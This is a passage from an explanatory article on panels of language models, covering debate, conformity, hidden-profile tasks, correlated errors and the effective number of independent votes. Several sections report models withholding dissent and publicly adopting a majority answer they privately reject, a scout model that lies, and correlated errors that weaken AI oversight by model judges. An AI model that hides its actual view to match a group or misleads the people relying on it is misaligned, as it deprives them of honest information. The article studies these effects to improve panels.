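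The other two remedies failed. With Private Anchor, members' private replies lost half their variance as early as replies in an untreated group did, so the members were not simply hiding their original opinions in public. With Role-Grounding Reasoning, a simple classifier could identify a member's role, such as nurse or accountant, from its message 74% of the time, up from 18%. But the groups whose roles became easier to recognise did not reliably keep more variance in their positions.

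### Members that argue and keep their answers

In Qian's experiment, the members hardly changed their answers. The experiment used 50 survey questions on political and social issues, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Panels had two or three members and consisted of copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, three different GPT-5.6 models, or a mixture of Terra with the open models Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Each member first chose one of the survey's answers and explained its view, without an assigned stance.

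The members then took turns replying to one another, for four turns in pairs and five in groups of three. Each turn was friendly, hostile or neutral. In a friendly turn, the member was told to seek common ground and concede good points. In a hostile turn, it was told to stress-test each position and not to agree without a substantive reason. A neutral turn had no extra instruction. After each reply, the member also reported how far it agreed with the message it was answering and gave its current answer to the survey question. The other members saw the reply but not these reports.

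Qian measured the debates in five ways. The ranges cover the different kinds of panel.

| Measure | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reported agreement | The member labels its reply on four levels, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" | Strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of friendly turns and 9.5–19.3% of hostile ones |
| Agreement in the text | Gemini 3.8 Flash labels the same reply without seeing the member's label or instruction | Identical labels for 81.8–92.2% of replies |
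| Change in a turn | Compare the member's chosen answer with its previous one, in pairs | 4.1–5.2% changed |
| Strength of the position | Read the probability that the two open models give to their chosen answer | After disagreement from the other member, up 3.0 points for Qwen and down 1.3 for Inkling |
| Change over the debate | Compare the member's first and last answers | 92.2–96.6% unchanged |

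Tone therefore affected members' comments about one another far more than their answers. In one debate, both members said they completely disagreed with the statement that university matters more for boys. Terra, which had been told to be hostile, endorsed Inkling's conclusion but disputed its claims that a university education is right for everybody and that people are entitled to one. Inkling conceded both points and rewrote its explanation, but kept its answer. A reader of the transcript would see a lively dispute, even though the two members had agreed from the start.

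When one member objected and the other then reported strong agreement with the objection, the second member changed its answer in every case in the panels of GPT-5.6 models and in 55% of cases in the mixed panels, though there were only 16 to 20 such cases per kind of panel. After an objection, Qwen usually lowered its rating of its own earlier explanation from "completely agree" to "mostly agree", while Inkling's rating seldom changed.

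Even under neutral instructions, members strongly agreed with 65 to 92% of the messages they answered, so perhaps they rarely had a reason to change their minds. Qian tested this in 300 cases from the mixed pairs by secretly instructing one member to oppose the central conclusion of the message before it. The other member, unaware of the instruction, strongly agreed in 6.3% of its replies instead of 50.0%. But it changed its answer in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the natural debates. Telling the bus panel to argue harder will probably add disagreement to the transcript, but it is unlikely to change many votes.

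### Do assigned opinions fade faster?

The two studies seem to contradict each other, since positions collapsed within a few rounds in one and barely moved in the other. One possible explanation is that an assigned stance fades, while the answer a model gives without an assigned stance persists. Neither study tested this.

Several observations are consistent with drift towards the underlying model's own view. The solo members in Fadel and colleagues' experiment drifted without reading anyone else's responses, though their prompts described the assigned stance as what their initial belief "was" and said that they could change it. The simulated partisans of Taubenfeld and colleagues also moved towards the opinion that the underlying model expressed without a persona. Such drift would not move a member that already states the model's own view.

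But the studies also differ in that Qian's models were much stronger and each member read one or two others instead of as many as 24. Small models also give up answers nobody assigned to them. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a small open model answer exam, moral and safety questions without any persona and then debate for twelve rounds. Of the groups that started divided, 94 to 99% ended unanimous, compared with about 36% in a solo control. However, identical copies are divided only when the model answers inconsistently, which was also true of the GPT-4o copies that changed their answers so often when asked to reconsider. So a model may keep its own answer only on questions it would answer the same way almost every time.

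Another possibility is that a member sticks to an answer it can see in its prompt. In Qian's study, members saw their first answers throughout the debate. Qwen gave the option it went on to choose a probability of 45.9% before its own answer appeared in the prompt and 93.0% afterwards. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, gave in to a majority 8% of the time when it could see its earlier answer and 89% of the time when that answer was hidden. In Fadel and colleagues' study, members saw their last message but none of the earlier ones.

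Swapping the models' positions could help show whether panels converge because assigned stances fade or because the models are weak. Suppose one model says in all 20 runs that the city should keep its buses, and another says just as consistently that it should switch to vans. In one panel, each model defends its own answer. In a second panel, the prompts assign each model the other's answer, so both panels start with the same two positions. If assigned stances fade, the second panel will converge more than the first, and its members will drift from their assigned answers even when each works alone. If the strength of the model matters more, weak models will converge in both panels and strong ones in neither. The researcher could then repeat the test with the earlier answers hidden, and with 25 members instead of two.

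### Giving in to the majority

When a question has a correct answer, researchers can also tell whether changing an answer improved it. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), each model answers alone, then is told that several other models unanimously prefer a different answer. Models often abandon correct answers under this pressure, and they switch to the group's answer rather than to one of the other options. The same pressure also corrects mistakes when the group is right. Under the remedies the paper tested, a model that keeps its correct answers more firmly also accepts fewer corrections.

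Gains and losses largely cancelled out when the GPT-4o copies read one another's answers. Hao and colleagues first showed members the others' answers without any reasons, and 29.3% of those that had kept their answer when reconsidering alone switched to another member's. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected a wrong answer, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 exchanged one wrong answer for another. Reading the others' reasoning produced another 487 switches, with slightly more from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In a vote over all 4,900 questions, members that had read one another's full reasoning scored 77.35%, the same as members that had reconsidered alone. The exchange corrected the majority answer on 107 questions, made it wrong on another 107, and used 57% more tokens.

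These members' answers depended heavily on how many of the others were right. In a further test, Hao and colleagues controlled how many of the four other answers were correct. GPT-4o's accuracy was 5.6% with none correct, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A single correct member therefore rarely persuades others when three members agree on a mistake.

A member may choose its answer before it writes any argument. Batra and colleagues made members answer immediately after reading the others' responses. Depending on the model, 48.5% to 65.4% of those that would go on to change their answer already gave the new one, compared with 12.6% to 35.4% in the solo control. Much of the reasoning in a debate transcript thus justifies a choice the member has already made. But the reasoning a member reads still affects its choice. With Qwen3.5-9B, the others' arguments moved the decision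 about twice as much as their answers alone did.

A speaker's influence also depends on how the prompt describes the speaker. A good track record swayed all three models more than a professorship, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a speaker with no description. The same text also had more influence when the prompt presented it as the member's own earlier opinion. Signing a panel's messages "the transport engineer" may therefore change how members weigh them, though Batra and colleagues did not test occupational roles.

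For two of the models, the majority answer after three rounds of debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote over the debaters' first answers. For the third, the gain was too small to be certain. But groups were unanimous and wrong 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than in the solo control. When a group that had first split two to one became unanimous, it chose the original majority's answer 73 to 83% of the time. On questions where members first disagreed, three members were about as informative as 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflecting alone.

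A member that joins the majority may still internally represent the premise behind its original answer. *Silent Dissent* found this in all four models by asking questions that require an intermediate step and reading the models' internal activity. Counting only public statements may therefore overestimate how many members the majority persuaded. Asking each member for a private answer helps only if that answer still differs from the public one, and in Fadel and colleagues' groups the private answers converged too.

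### Shared misconceptions

Why should a model that can solve a problem alone yield to copies of itself? Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate*, offered a mathematical explanation in 2024. They treat a model as inferring which underlying idea best accounts for the question and for the messages it has read. A member gives each idea θ a starting weight *w*(θ), based on the question, and multiplies it by the probability of every message under that idea:

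*w*(θ) × *P*(*z*₁ | θ) × … × *P*(*z*ₙ | θ)

Suppose a member starts out eight times as confident in the right idea as in a common misconception. It then reads messages that are each twice as likely if the misconception is true as if the right idea is. After three such messages the odds are even, because 2³ = 8. After six, the member favours the misconception by eight to one. This calculation treats every message as independent evidence. If the six messages come from members that learned the misconception from similar training data, together they provide little more evidence than one message would, but the calculation still counts all six in full.

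Estornell and Liu derive three consequences. When enough messages are similar, the idea they share determines the next reply regardless of everything else, including the question. In a panel of identical copies, the chance that another round changes the leading idea shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. The more members share a misconception at the start, the lower the panel's expected accuracy at the end. The proofs simplify considerably by assuming that a model's reply depends on the messages only through the idea it infers from them.

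In their experiments, models tended to follow the majority, at least models of that time, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. A model read eleven answers, some of which gave a target answer that the researchers had picked at random. The more often the target answer appeared, the more likely the model was to repeat it. Passing on only the five most dissimilar answers weakened this effect. The researchers combined this method with two others, which were to prefer answers close to the question and to have a model look for errors and correct them. Together, the three methods raised the accuracy of six copies of GPT-3.5 on school-level exam questions from 74% to 79%. None of these methods adds knowledge that every member lacks. If all the members believe the bus forecast is sound because they learned the same bad rule of thumb, selecting the most varied messages will not reveal the mistake.

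### Facts that only one member knows

The members in these experiments mostly had the same information. Discussion ought to be more useful when each member knows something the others don't. Social psychologists have studied this since 1985 with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong option and the facts that reveal the right one are each known to only one member. A review of many such studies, cited in *Consilience* (2026), found that human groups discuss shared facts much more than facts only one person knows, and find the right answer less often than groups in which everyone has all the facts.

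Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a set of 65 such tasks called HiddenBench. In one, four members must choose where to evacuate people. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, beyond a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school without privacy, and that there is a mudslide on its walking trails. Each member also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, or a huge fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. No member can work that out alone, and none knows that the others have different information.

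Across 15 models, groups chose correctly in 30.1% of cases after discussion, while a single member given all the facts was right in 80.7%. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1%. Skill at solving the tasks alone poorly predicted success in a group. For example, some GPT-5 versions did very well when given all the facts but did no better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini.

To see where the groups went wrong, Li and colleagues varied the procedure for GPT-4.1 on three of the tasks.

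| Procedure | Accuracy after discussion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion, 15 rounds | 23.3% |
| Ordinary discussion, 20 rounds | 13.3% |
| An extra member summarises each round | 10.0% |
| Members know that their information may differ | 36.7% |
| Members must share all their information | 46.7% |
| One of the four members takes an adversarial stance | 49.2% |
| Two of the four do | 34.2% |
| Every member's facts appear in the first round | 96.7% |

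The members combined the facts easily once all of them had been shared. They failed because they settled on an option before then, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's members also did with their scattered evidence. A summary of the discussion cannot include a fact that nobody has mentioned, and more rounds gave the group more time to settle on the wrong option. A dissenter helped, probably by keeping the question open for longer. The best models asked for missing information or noticed when someone shared it, as in "Your point about the dam is new to me".

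This evidence is limited to three tasks and an older model, and the failure is not universal. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a similar test in which groups of four Claude models chose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties to buy. In 400 episodes per model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 picked the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, although a single model given all the facts was right almost every time. The result for Mythos 5 suggests that better models can overcome much of the problem without a special procedure.

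### When members keep dissent to themselves

Even a member that has the decisive fact may vote with the majority. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, calculate how much of this a group can tolerate. Their mathematical model has three rates. The withholding rate *c* is how often a member that privately disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway. The internalisation rate *a* is how often such a member then adopts that answer in private too. The correction rate γ is how far open dissent moves members towards the right answer, minus any moves away from it.

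Imagine a group in which only a few members are right. In each round, a share *c* of them keep quiet, and a fraction *a* of those are lost to the majority. The remaining 1 − *c* speak up and win converts at the rate γ. The number of members who are right is therefore multiplied each round by

1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)γ

The minority grows if this factor exceeds 1, which happens when *c* is below γ/(γ + *a*). If *a* is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the threshold is about 0.55. At a withholding rate of 0.4, the minority grows by 16% a round, but at 0.7 it shrinks by 17% a round and the group settles on the wrong answer.

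Mansuri and colleagues estimated the rates for nine models on hidden-profile tasks by asking each member for a public and a private answer in every round. Members withheld more when told to value cohesion and less when told to answer honestly. The further a group's withholding rate was above its threshold, the less the group gained from discussion. The gain almost vanished when the researchers made every dissenter withhold. Making every dissenter speak up helped only GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models in that test already gave the same answers in public as in private.

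Models that reason before answering voiced more dissent, but they also adopted the majority's answer in private more often and tended to share the clues that supported their own choice. Discussion helped more with the reasoning switched off. The members could exchange only a recommendation and at most one clue per round, so free discussion might give different results. Still, the city can add an instruction to be honest at no cost, and the same instruction could also have each member list every fact it holds before anyone recommends an option.

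A panel can also trust a single member too much. In another of Anthropic's tests, a model chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Remedies for conformity may make a model worse at accepting corrections, but Mythos 5 did best both at listening to a lone member who was right and at discounting a liar.

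### Debate and variety in creative work

A group that writes stories or looks for research ideas needs variety for its own sake, and copies of one model may lack it even before they read one another's work. When Anthropic asked agents for short fiction on any subject, several in separate runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

Debate can narrow the range of outputs further while improving each one. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model debate for two rounds, had the same model pick the best result, and repeated this 15 times for every prompt. Their variety score runs from 1, when five outputs have the same meaning, to 5, when they are entirely different. The table shows the results for scientific ideas, which a larger model scored for quality out of 100.

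| | Qwen3-8B: quality | Qwen3-8B: variety | Gemma 3 12B: quality | Gemma 3 12B: variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 66.5 | 2.54 | 75.3 | 2.69 |
| Debate among plain copies | 74.0 | 2.47 | 82.5 | 2.44 |
| Debate with occupational personas | 72.2 | 2.58 | 81.9 | 2.70 |
| Debate with thinking styles and distant peers | 71.5 | 3.04 | 82.2 | 3.51 |

Picking the best of five answers without a debate produced answers about as varied as a single model's, so the loss of variety came from the models reading one another's answers rather than from the selection. Personas made the members' first answers more varied, but that advantage shrank about as fast as the variety among copies without personas.

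The last row is Nguyen and colleagues' own method. Each member receives a way of thinking, such as logical, emotional or analogical, and reads only the two answers least like its own. Human judges found the method's outputs more varied than those of plain debate for 35 of 40 prompts, and mostly saw little difference in quality. The thinking styles and the selection of answers both contributed to the variety. When members had thinking styles, variety on the science prompts was 2.75 if they read the two answers most like their own, 2.88 if they read two at random and 3.04 if they read the two least like their own.

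A thinking style resembles the method frames that a city could give its bus panel, such as an instruction to look only for counterexamples. But the prompts repeated the thinking style in every round, whereas the occupational personas were assigned before the debate began, so some of the advantage may come from the repetition rather than the kind of frame. Nguyen and colleagues also describe cases in which the extra variety reduced relevance or broke a constraint in the prompt.

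## Shared errors and the number of independent votes

Members become more alike when they read one another's answers, but members that never communicate can also make the same mistakes. The case for voting depends on such shared mistakes being uncommon. Researchers can test this on questions with correct answers by checking whether members get the same ones wrong.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet published his theorem in 1785. An odd number *n* of voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with the same probability *p*, and their errors are independent, which means that learning that one voter is wrong does not change the odds that another is. The probability that the majority is right is then

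*P*ₙ = Σ C(*n*, *m*) *p*ᵐ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵐ, summed over every *m* greater than *n*/2

where *m* is the number of voters who are right and C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to pick *m* voters out of *n*. If *p* is above one half, *P*ₙ rises towards 1 as voters join. If *p* is below one half, it falls towards 0. With *p* = 67.5%, a majority of nine voters is right about 87% of the time and a majority of 25 about 97%.

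These gains depend on the votes being independent. If eight of the nine voters copy the ninth, the majority is right 67.5% of the time, as often as the ninth voter alone. Real panels fall somewhere between full independence and full copying.

### From correlation to effective votes

The effective number of votes measures this. Let *X*ᵢ be member *i*'s error on a question, either scored as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, or measured as the amount by which an estimate misses. Suppose that across many questions every member's error has the same variance σ² and the errors of every pair of members have the same correlation ρ, so each pair has covariance ρσ².

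The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of each pair. With *k* members there are *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs. Dividing the sum by *k* to get the average divides its variance by *k*²:

Var(*X̄*) = (1/*k*²)[*k*σ² + *k*(*k* − 1)ρσ²] = (σ²/*k*)[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

For *n* independent members, the variance of the average would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the number of independent members whose average varies as much as the panel's:

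*n*ₑ = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

The effective number of independent votes is *k* when ρ is 0 and 1 when ρ is 1. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so even a small correlation limits it, however many members are added.

| Correlation ρ | 3 members | 9 members | 30 members | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 7.69 | 10.00 |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.46 | 4.41 | 5.00 |
| 0.391 | 1.68 | 2.18 | 2.43 | 2.56 |
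| 0.6 | 1.36 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

### Nine judges

The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Its panel had nine models from seven companies: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Kohli calls them judges because companies use such panels to grade text. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For example, "The last bus leaves at eleven" implies "No bus leaves at midnight". A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct.

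Each model's record was a row of 1,000 zeros and ones, with a one for every error. Kohli correlated these rows for all 36 pairs of models. The correlations, called phi coefficients, ranged from 0.161 to 0.603 and averaged 0.391. The nine models were therefore equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges.

All nine models were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of items that all nine got wrong would have been less than one. Even if each model had been wrong half the time, nine independent models would all have been wrong on only about two items in 1,000. On 29 of the 51 items, the models gave the same wrong label, so a user would have seen a unanimous panel. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% if errors had been independent.

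The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items and its best member, Qwen3-32B, on 71.8%. To estimate how well independent judges would have done, Kohli measured how often each model gave each label for each correct answer, then simulated votes drawn separately from these rates. The simulated panel scored about 94%. This is higher than the 87% in the two-option example partly because wrong votes can split between two wrong labels. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

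Weighting each model's vote by its accuracy raised the score only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Changing the wording, the order of the labels or the temperature barely changed the effective number of independent votes. Asking the models to reason before answering lowered it to 1.94, because the correlation rose to 0.456.

Kohli did not test frames, but the formula also applies to the personas that Upravitelev and colleagues used to compare stories. Given how strongly their errors were correlated, the 18 practitioner personas were equivalent to about 2.4 independent votes and the 13 lay reader personas to about 2.0. The 18 elaborate practitioner personas, run on three models, thus provided roughly as much independence as nine unframed models from seven companies, though on a different task.

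### Agreement between models that are both wrong

Two models that are usually right will agree on most questions because both give the correct answer. A measure of how similar their mistakes are therefore has to correct for accuracy.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used data from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The first leaderboard had the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. The average pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. The second had the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The average pair there chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected by chance.

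When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, shared a base architecture or were similar in size. On the larger leaderboard, a shared company added 6.6 percentage points to this agreement rate and a shared architecture added 7.6. After adjusting for the other features, Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed.

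Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, kept all the questions and subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. If two independent models are right with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options of a question with *m* options, they agree with probability

*E* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)/(*m* − 1)

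If two models would agree by chance with probability *E* and they agree with probability *O*, their similarity is (*O* − *E*)/(1 − *E*). It is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical answers. Two models that are each right 90% of the time on four-option questions would agree on 81.3% of them by chance, so observed agreement of 87% gives a similarity of 0.3. Two models that are each right half the time would agree on 33.3% by chance, and need to agree on only 53% to reach the same similarity. Goel and colleagues calculate *O* from the probabilities that the models assign to each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options do not count as disagreeing completely.

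In one study, researchers sorted 130 models into five bands of accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. On both benchmarks in the study, similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Some of that rise may occur because more accurate models guess less. A weak model often picks at random, and random errors are unrelated. As models learn more, a growing share of their remaining mistakes have a cause that other models may share.

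Similarity can rise while shared errors become rarer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard identity for two models with error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂:

P(both wrong) = *e*₁*e*₂ + ρ√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

Two models that each err 40% of the time, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, are both wrong on 23.2% of questions. If their error rates fall to 10% while the correlation doubles to 0.6, they are both wrong on 6.4%. But when one is wrong, the chance that the other is wrong too rises from 58% to 64%. Agreement between the better models is therefore more trustworthy, but the second model catches a smaller share of the first one's mistakes.

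The identity also explains why a modest drop in correlation may barely reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models classify claims as true or false, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of cases in which both models accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly.

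### Newer models

The models on those leaderboards are now old. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models that were on sale in June 2026, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 down to small open ones. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.53 on competition mathematics, so together the 67 models were worth about 1.9 independent votes. The average correlation was 0.25 among the 52 models with complete results on a multiple-choice science exam, so together they were worth about 3.8 votes. In a smaller pool of 15 models answering a mixture of questions, the correlation was 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families.

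Newer models still share many errors, including with models from other companies. It is less clear whether similarity still rises with capability, because none of the 2026 studies repeats Goel and colleagues' comparison of accuracy bands. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found that strong models gave similar answers regardless of which company made them, but it did not correct for accuracy, and two strong models agree whenever they are both right. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a clear exception to the trend. Over 62 tasks, most models' error scores rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.90, while the two best models, a Claude and a Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12.

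Forecasts show how much the choice of measure matters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions. By the formula, a city that asked all three for a ridership forecast would get the equivalent of 1.2 independent forecasts. But part of this correlation comes from the events themselves, since a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. Two forecasters who gave every event its true probability would have perfectly correlated errors. The paper compares this 0.77 with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, a range taken from earlier research on human crowds.

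### What a vote loses

Manrique and colleagues asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. If 15 models with the same average accuracy had erred independently, their majority would have been right about 98% of the time. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

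The vote beat the models' average accuracy of 74.5% by almost ten points, and only four of the 15 models did better. A user who doesn't know which model is best could reasonably prefer the vote. Manrique and colleagues knew which was best only because they had an answer key. Some of the vote's loss to the best model came from unequal ability, since the weakest models, which were right less than 60% of the time, had the same voting weight as the strongest.

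At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the collective "knows" the answer but that no voting rule can recover it without an answer key. The figure is weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks, because each question had four options and 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

### The ceiling on combining models

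Chen derives a limit on a panel's accuracy from β, the share of questions that every member gets wrong. A vote, or any other procedure that ends by choosing one of the members' answers, must fail on those questions, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β. Its gain over the best member is therefore at most that member's error rate minus β.

On 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best model scored 83.6%, and all 67 models failed on 5.2% of the problems. The ceiling was therefore 94.8%, 11.2 points above the best model's score. However, the 5.2% is only 17 problems, and the best score is surprisingly low for 2026 models on problems of this kind. Chen's program marked answers by matching them against the key, so models may have answered some of the 17 correctly in a form that the program did not recognise.

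Pairwise correlations cannot reveal β, as two panels of three members and four questions show. A cross marks an error.

| | Panel A: members 1, 2, 3 | Panel B: members 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✗ ✗ ✗ |
| Question 2 | ✓ ✗ ✗ | ✗ ✓ ✓ |
| Question 3 | ✗ ✓ ✗ | ✓ ✗ ✓ |
| Question 4 | ✗ ✗ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✗ |

In both panels, every member is wrong on two questions and every pair is wrong together on one, so all the correlations are zero and the effective number of votes is three. But the majority is right on one question in panel A and on three in panel B. Panel A has a ceiling of 100%, because at least one member is right on each question, while panel B's ceiling is 75%. The effective number of votes therefore summarizes how pairs of members behave, and cannot replace counting how often the majority is right.

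The difference matters more in large panels. In Chen's data, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 language models would fail together on 2.1% of the mathematics problems, but they did so on 5.2%. The prediction was accurate for pairs, and the shortfall grew as Chen added models. Nearly all the models seem to fail together on a few questions, a pattern that the average correlation does not capture.

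Multiple-choice questions hide such failures because a model can guess the right option. The 52 models never all failed the same question on the science exam. Chen then took 79 of the questions, removed the options and had the models write their own answers, which five other models marked. Every model failed on ten of them (12.7%). This suggests that panels writing free reports on a city's buses share more errors than multiple-choice results imply, though the models that marked the answers could have made errors too.

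### When more votes do not help

Extra votes don't help on questions that the members usually get wrong. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models yes-or-no questions, querying each model 25 times per question, and pooled the 125 votes. The questions covered common sense, general facts, future events and Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard expert exam. No voting rule consistently beat a single answer. On the expert questions, gpt-oss-120b was right in 11.7% of its answers and 8.7% of its majority votes. On factual questions, voting raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 74.0% to 79.9%, as the jury theorem would suggest.

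The expert questions exaggerate the problem because the exam's makers had discarded questions that leading models of the time could already answer, which selects for questions on which models are confidently wrong. There were also only 35 questions, and random guessing would have scored 50%.

One of the rules was designed for cases where most voters are wrong. When people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most may say yes, although the capital is Harrisburg. Those who know this also expect most people to get it wrong. If 80% vote yes but voters predicted on average that 92% would, "no" has 20% of the vote instead of the predicted 8%, and the rule picks it because it is more popular than expected. This works only if a minority knows the right answer and also knows that most others will get it wrong. Such a minority was rare among the models, which were better at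 predicting other models' answers than at telling which answer was correct.

Votes do better when the members' errors overlap less. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), one strong model wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and agreement with other models' answers decided which one to submit. This beat a vote among the 12 solutions on all seven benchmarks, in one case by 56.7% to 36.7%. Chen found a smaller benefit when comparing several models of similar accuracy with repeated samples of the best one. The correlation between errors was 0.80 for the repeated samples and 0.42 for the different models, and with three votes each, the different models scored an average of 2.7 points higher. When models were not matched for accuracy, a vote among three usually did worse than the best of the three.

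### Thirty estimates of one number

Numerical estimates let researchers separate the error that all copies of a model share from the error that varies between runs. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, used Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee the visitors to a conference drank. Fifteen open models gave 2.51 million answers to 529 such problems. The researchers measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate of 1,000 for a true value of 100 has an error of 1.

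For each model, run *k*'s error on problem *j* is

*e*ⱼₖ = μ + *c*ⱼ + *u*ⱼₖ

Here μ is the model's average error over all problems, *c*ⱼ is the extra error that all its runs share on problem *j*, and *u*ⱼₖ is what varies between runs. Suppose a model's estimates for one problem have errors of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. Averaging them removes the differences between runs but leaves an error of 2.0, or a factor of 100, which more runs would not reduce.

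For the median model, the error its runs shared on each problem accounted for 90.6% of the variance, so thirty runs were equivalent to 1.1 independent runs. Averaging thirty runs reduced the error by 1.7%. If the runs had been unbiased on each problem, averaging them would have reduced the error by 74 to 79%. Three rounds of debate among five copies of a model reduced the differences between their answers by 93% but left the shared error unchanged.

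The copies' errors were independent on any given problem but correlated across problems. After Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the average error for the problem and the run, one copy's remaining error was almost no help in predicting another's. The errors correlate across problems because when one copy misses badly on a problem, the others do too. Checking that the copies did not influence one another therefore does not show that their average will be accurate.

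Different models made many of the same errors. Single answers from two different models had an error correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.91 for two answers from the same model. All fifteen models overestimated quantities below about two million and underestimated larger ones, but this pattern explained only about 17% of the error shared between runs. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used only one of those models. No mixture did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

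These models had at most 72 billion parameters, ran with extended reasoning switched off and could write only about a page. Larger models that reason at length may share fewer errors on such problems.

### Why models err alike

Different companies train their models on much of the same text, so their models can separately pick up the same mistakes and gaps. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 12,000 questions about the features of 300 writing systems. They differed in which scripts they knew well, but they overestimated and underestimated the same features. One company's methods can't easily explain this pattern.

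Some models are also connected more closely, since they may share a base model, or one may learn from text that another wrote, which is called distillation. Kim and colleagues' regression fits this, since models with a shared architecture or developer matched more often when wrong. But in Kohli's panel, pairs from the same company had correlations of about 0.44, hardly above the 0.39 for other pairs. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, so a high correlation doesn't require a common developer.

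Tuning, the later training that teaches a model how to answer users, may add to the effect. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors became more similar as capability rose, and that this trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit that traces dependence between model families to shared training text, distillation and similar tuning methods. These causes are hard to separate because developers who use the same text often use similar tuning.

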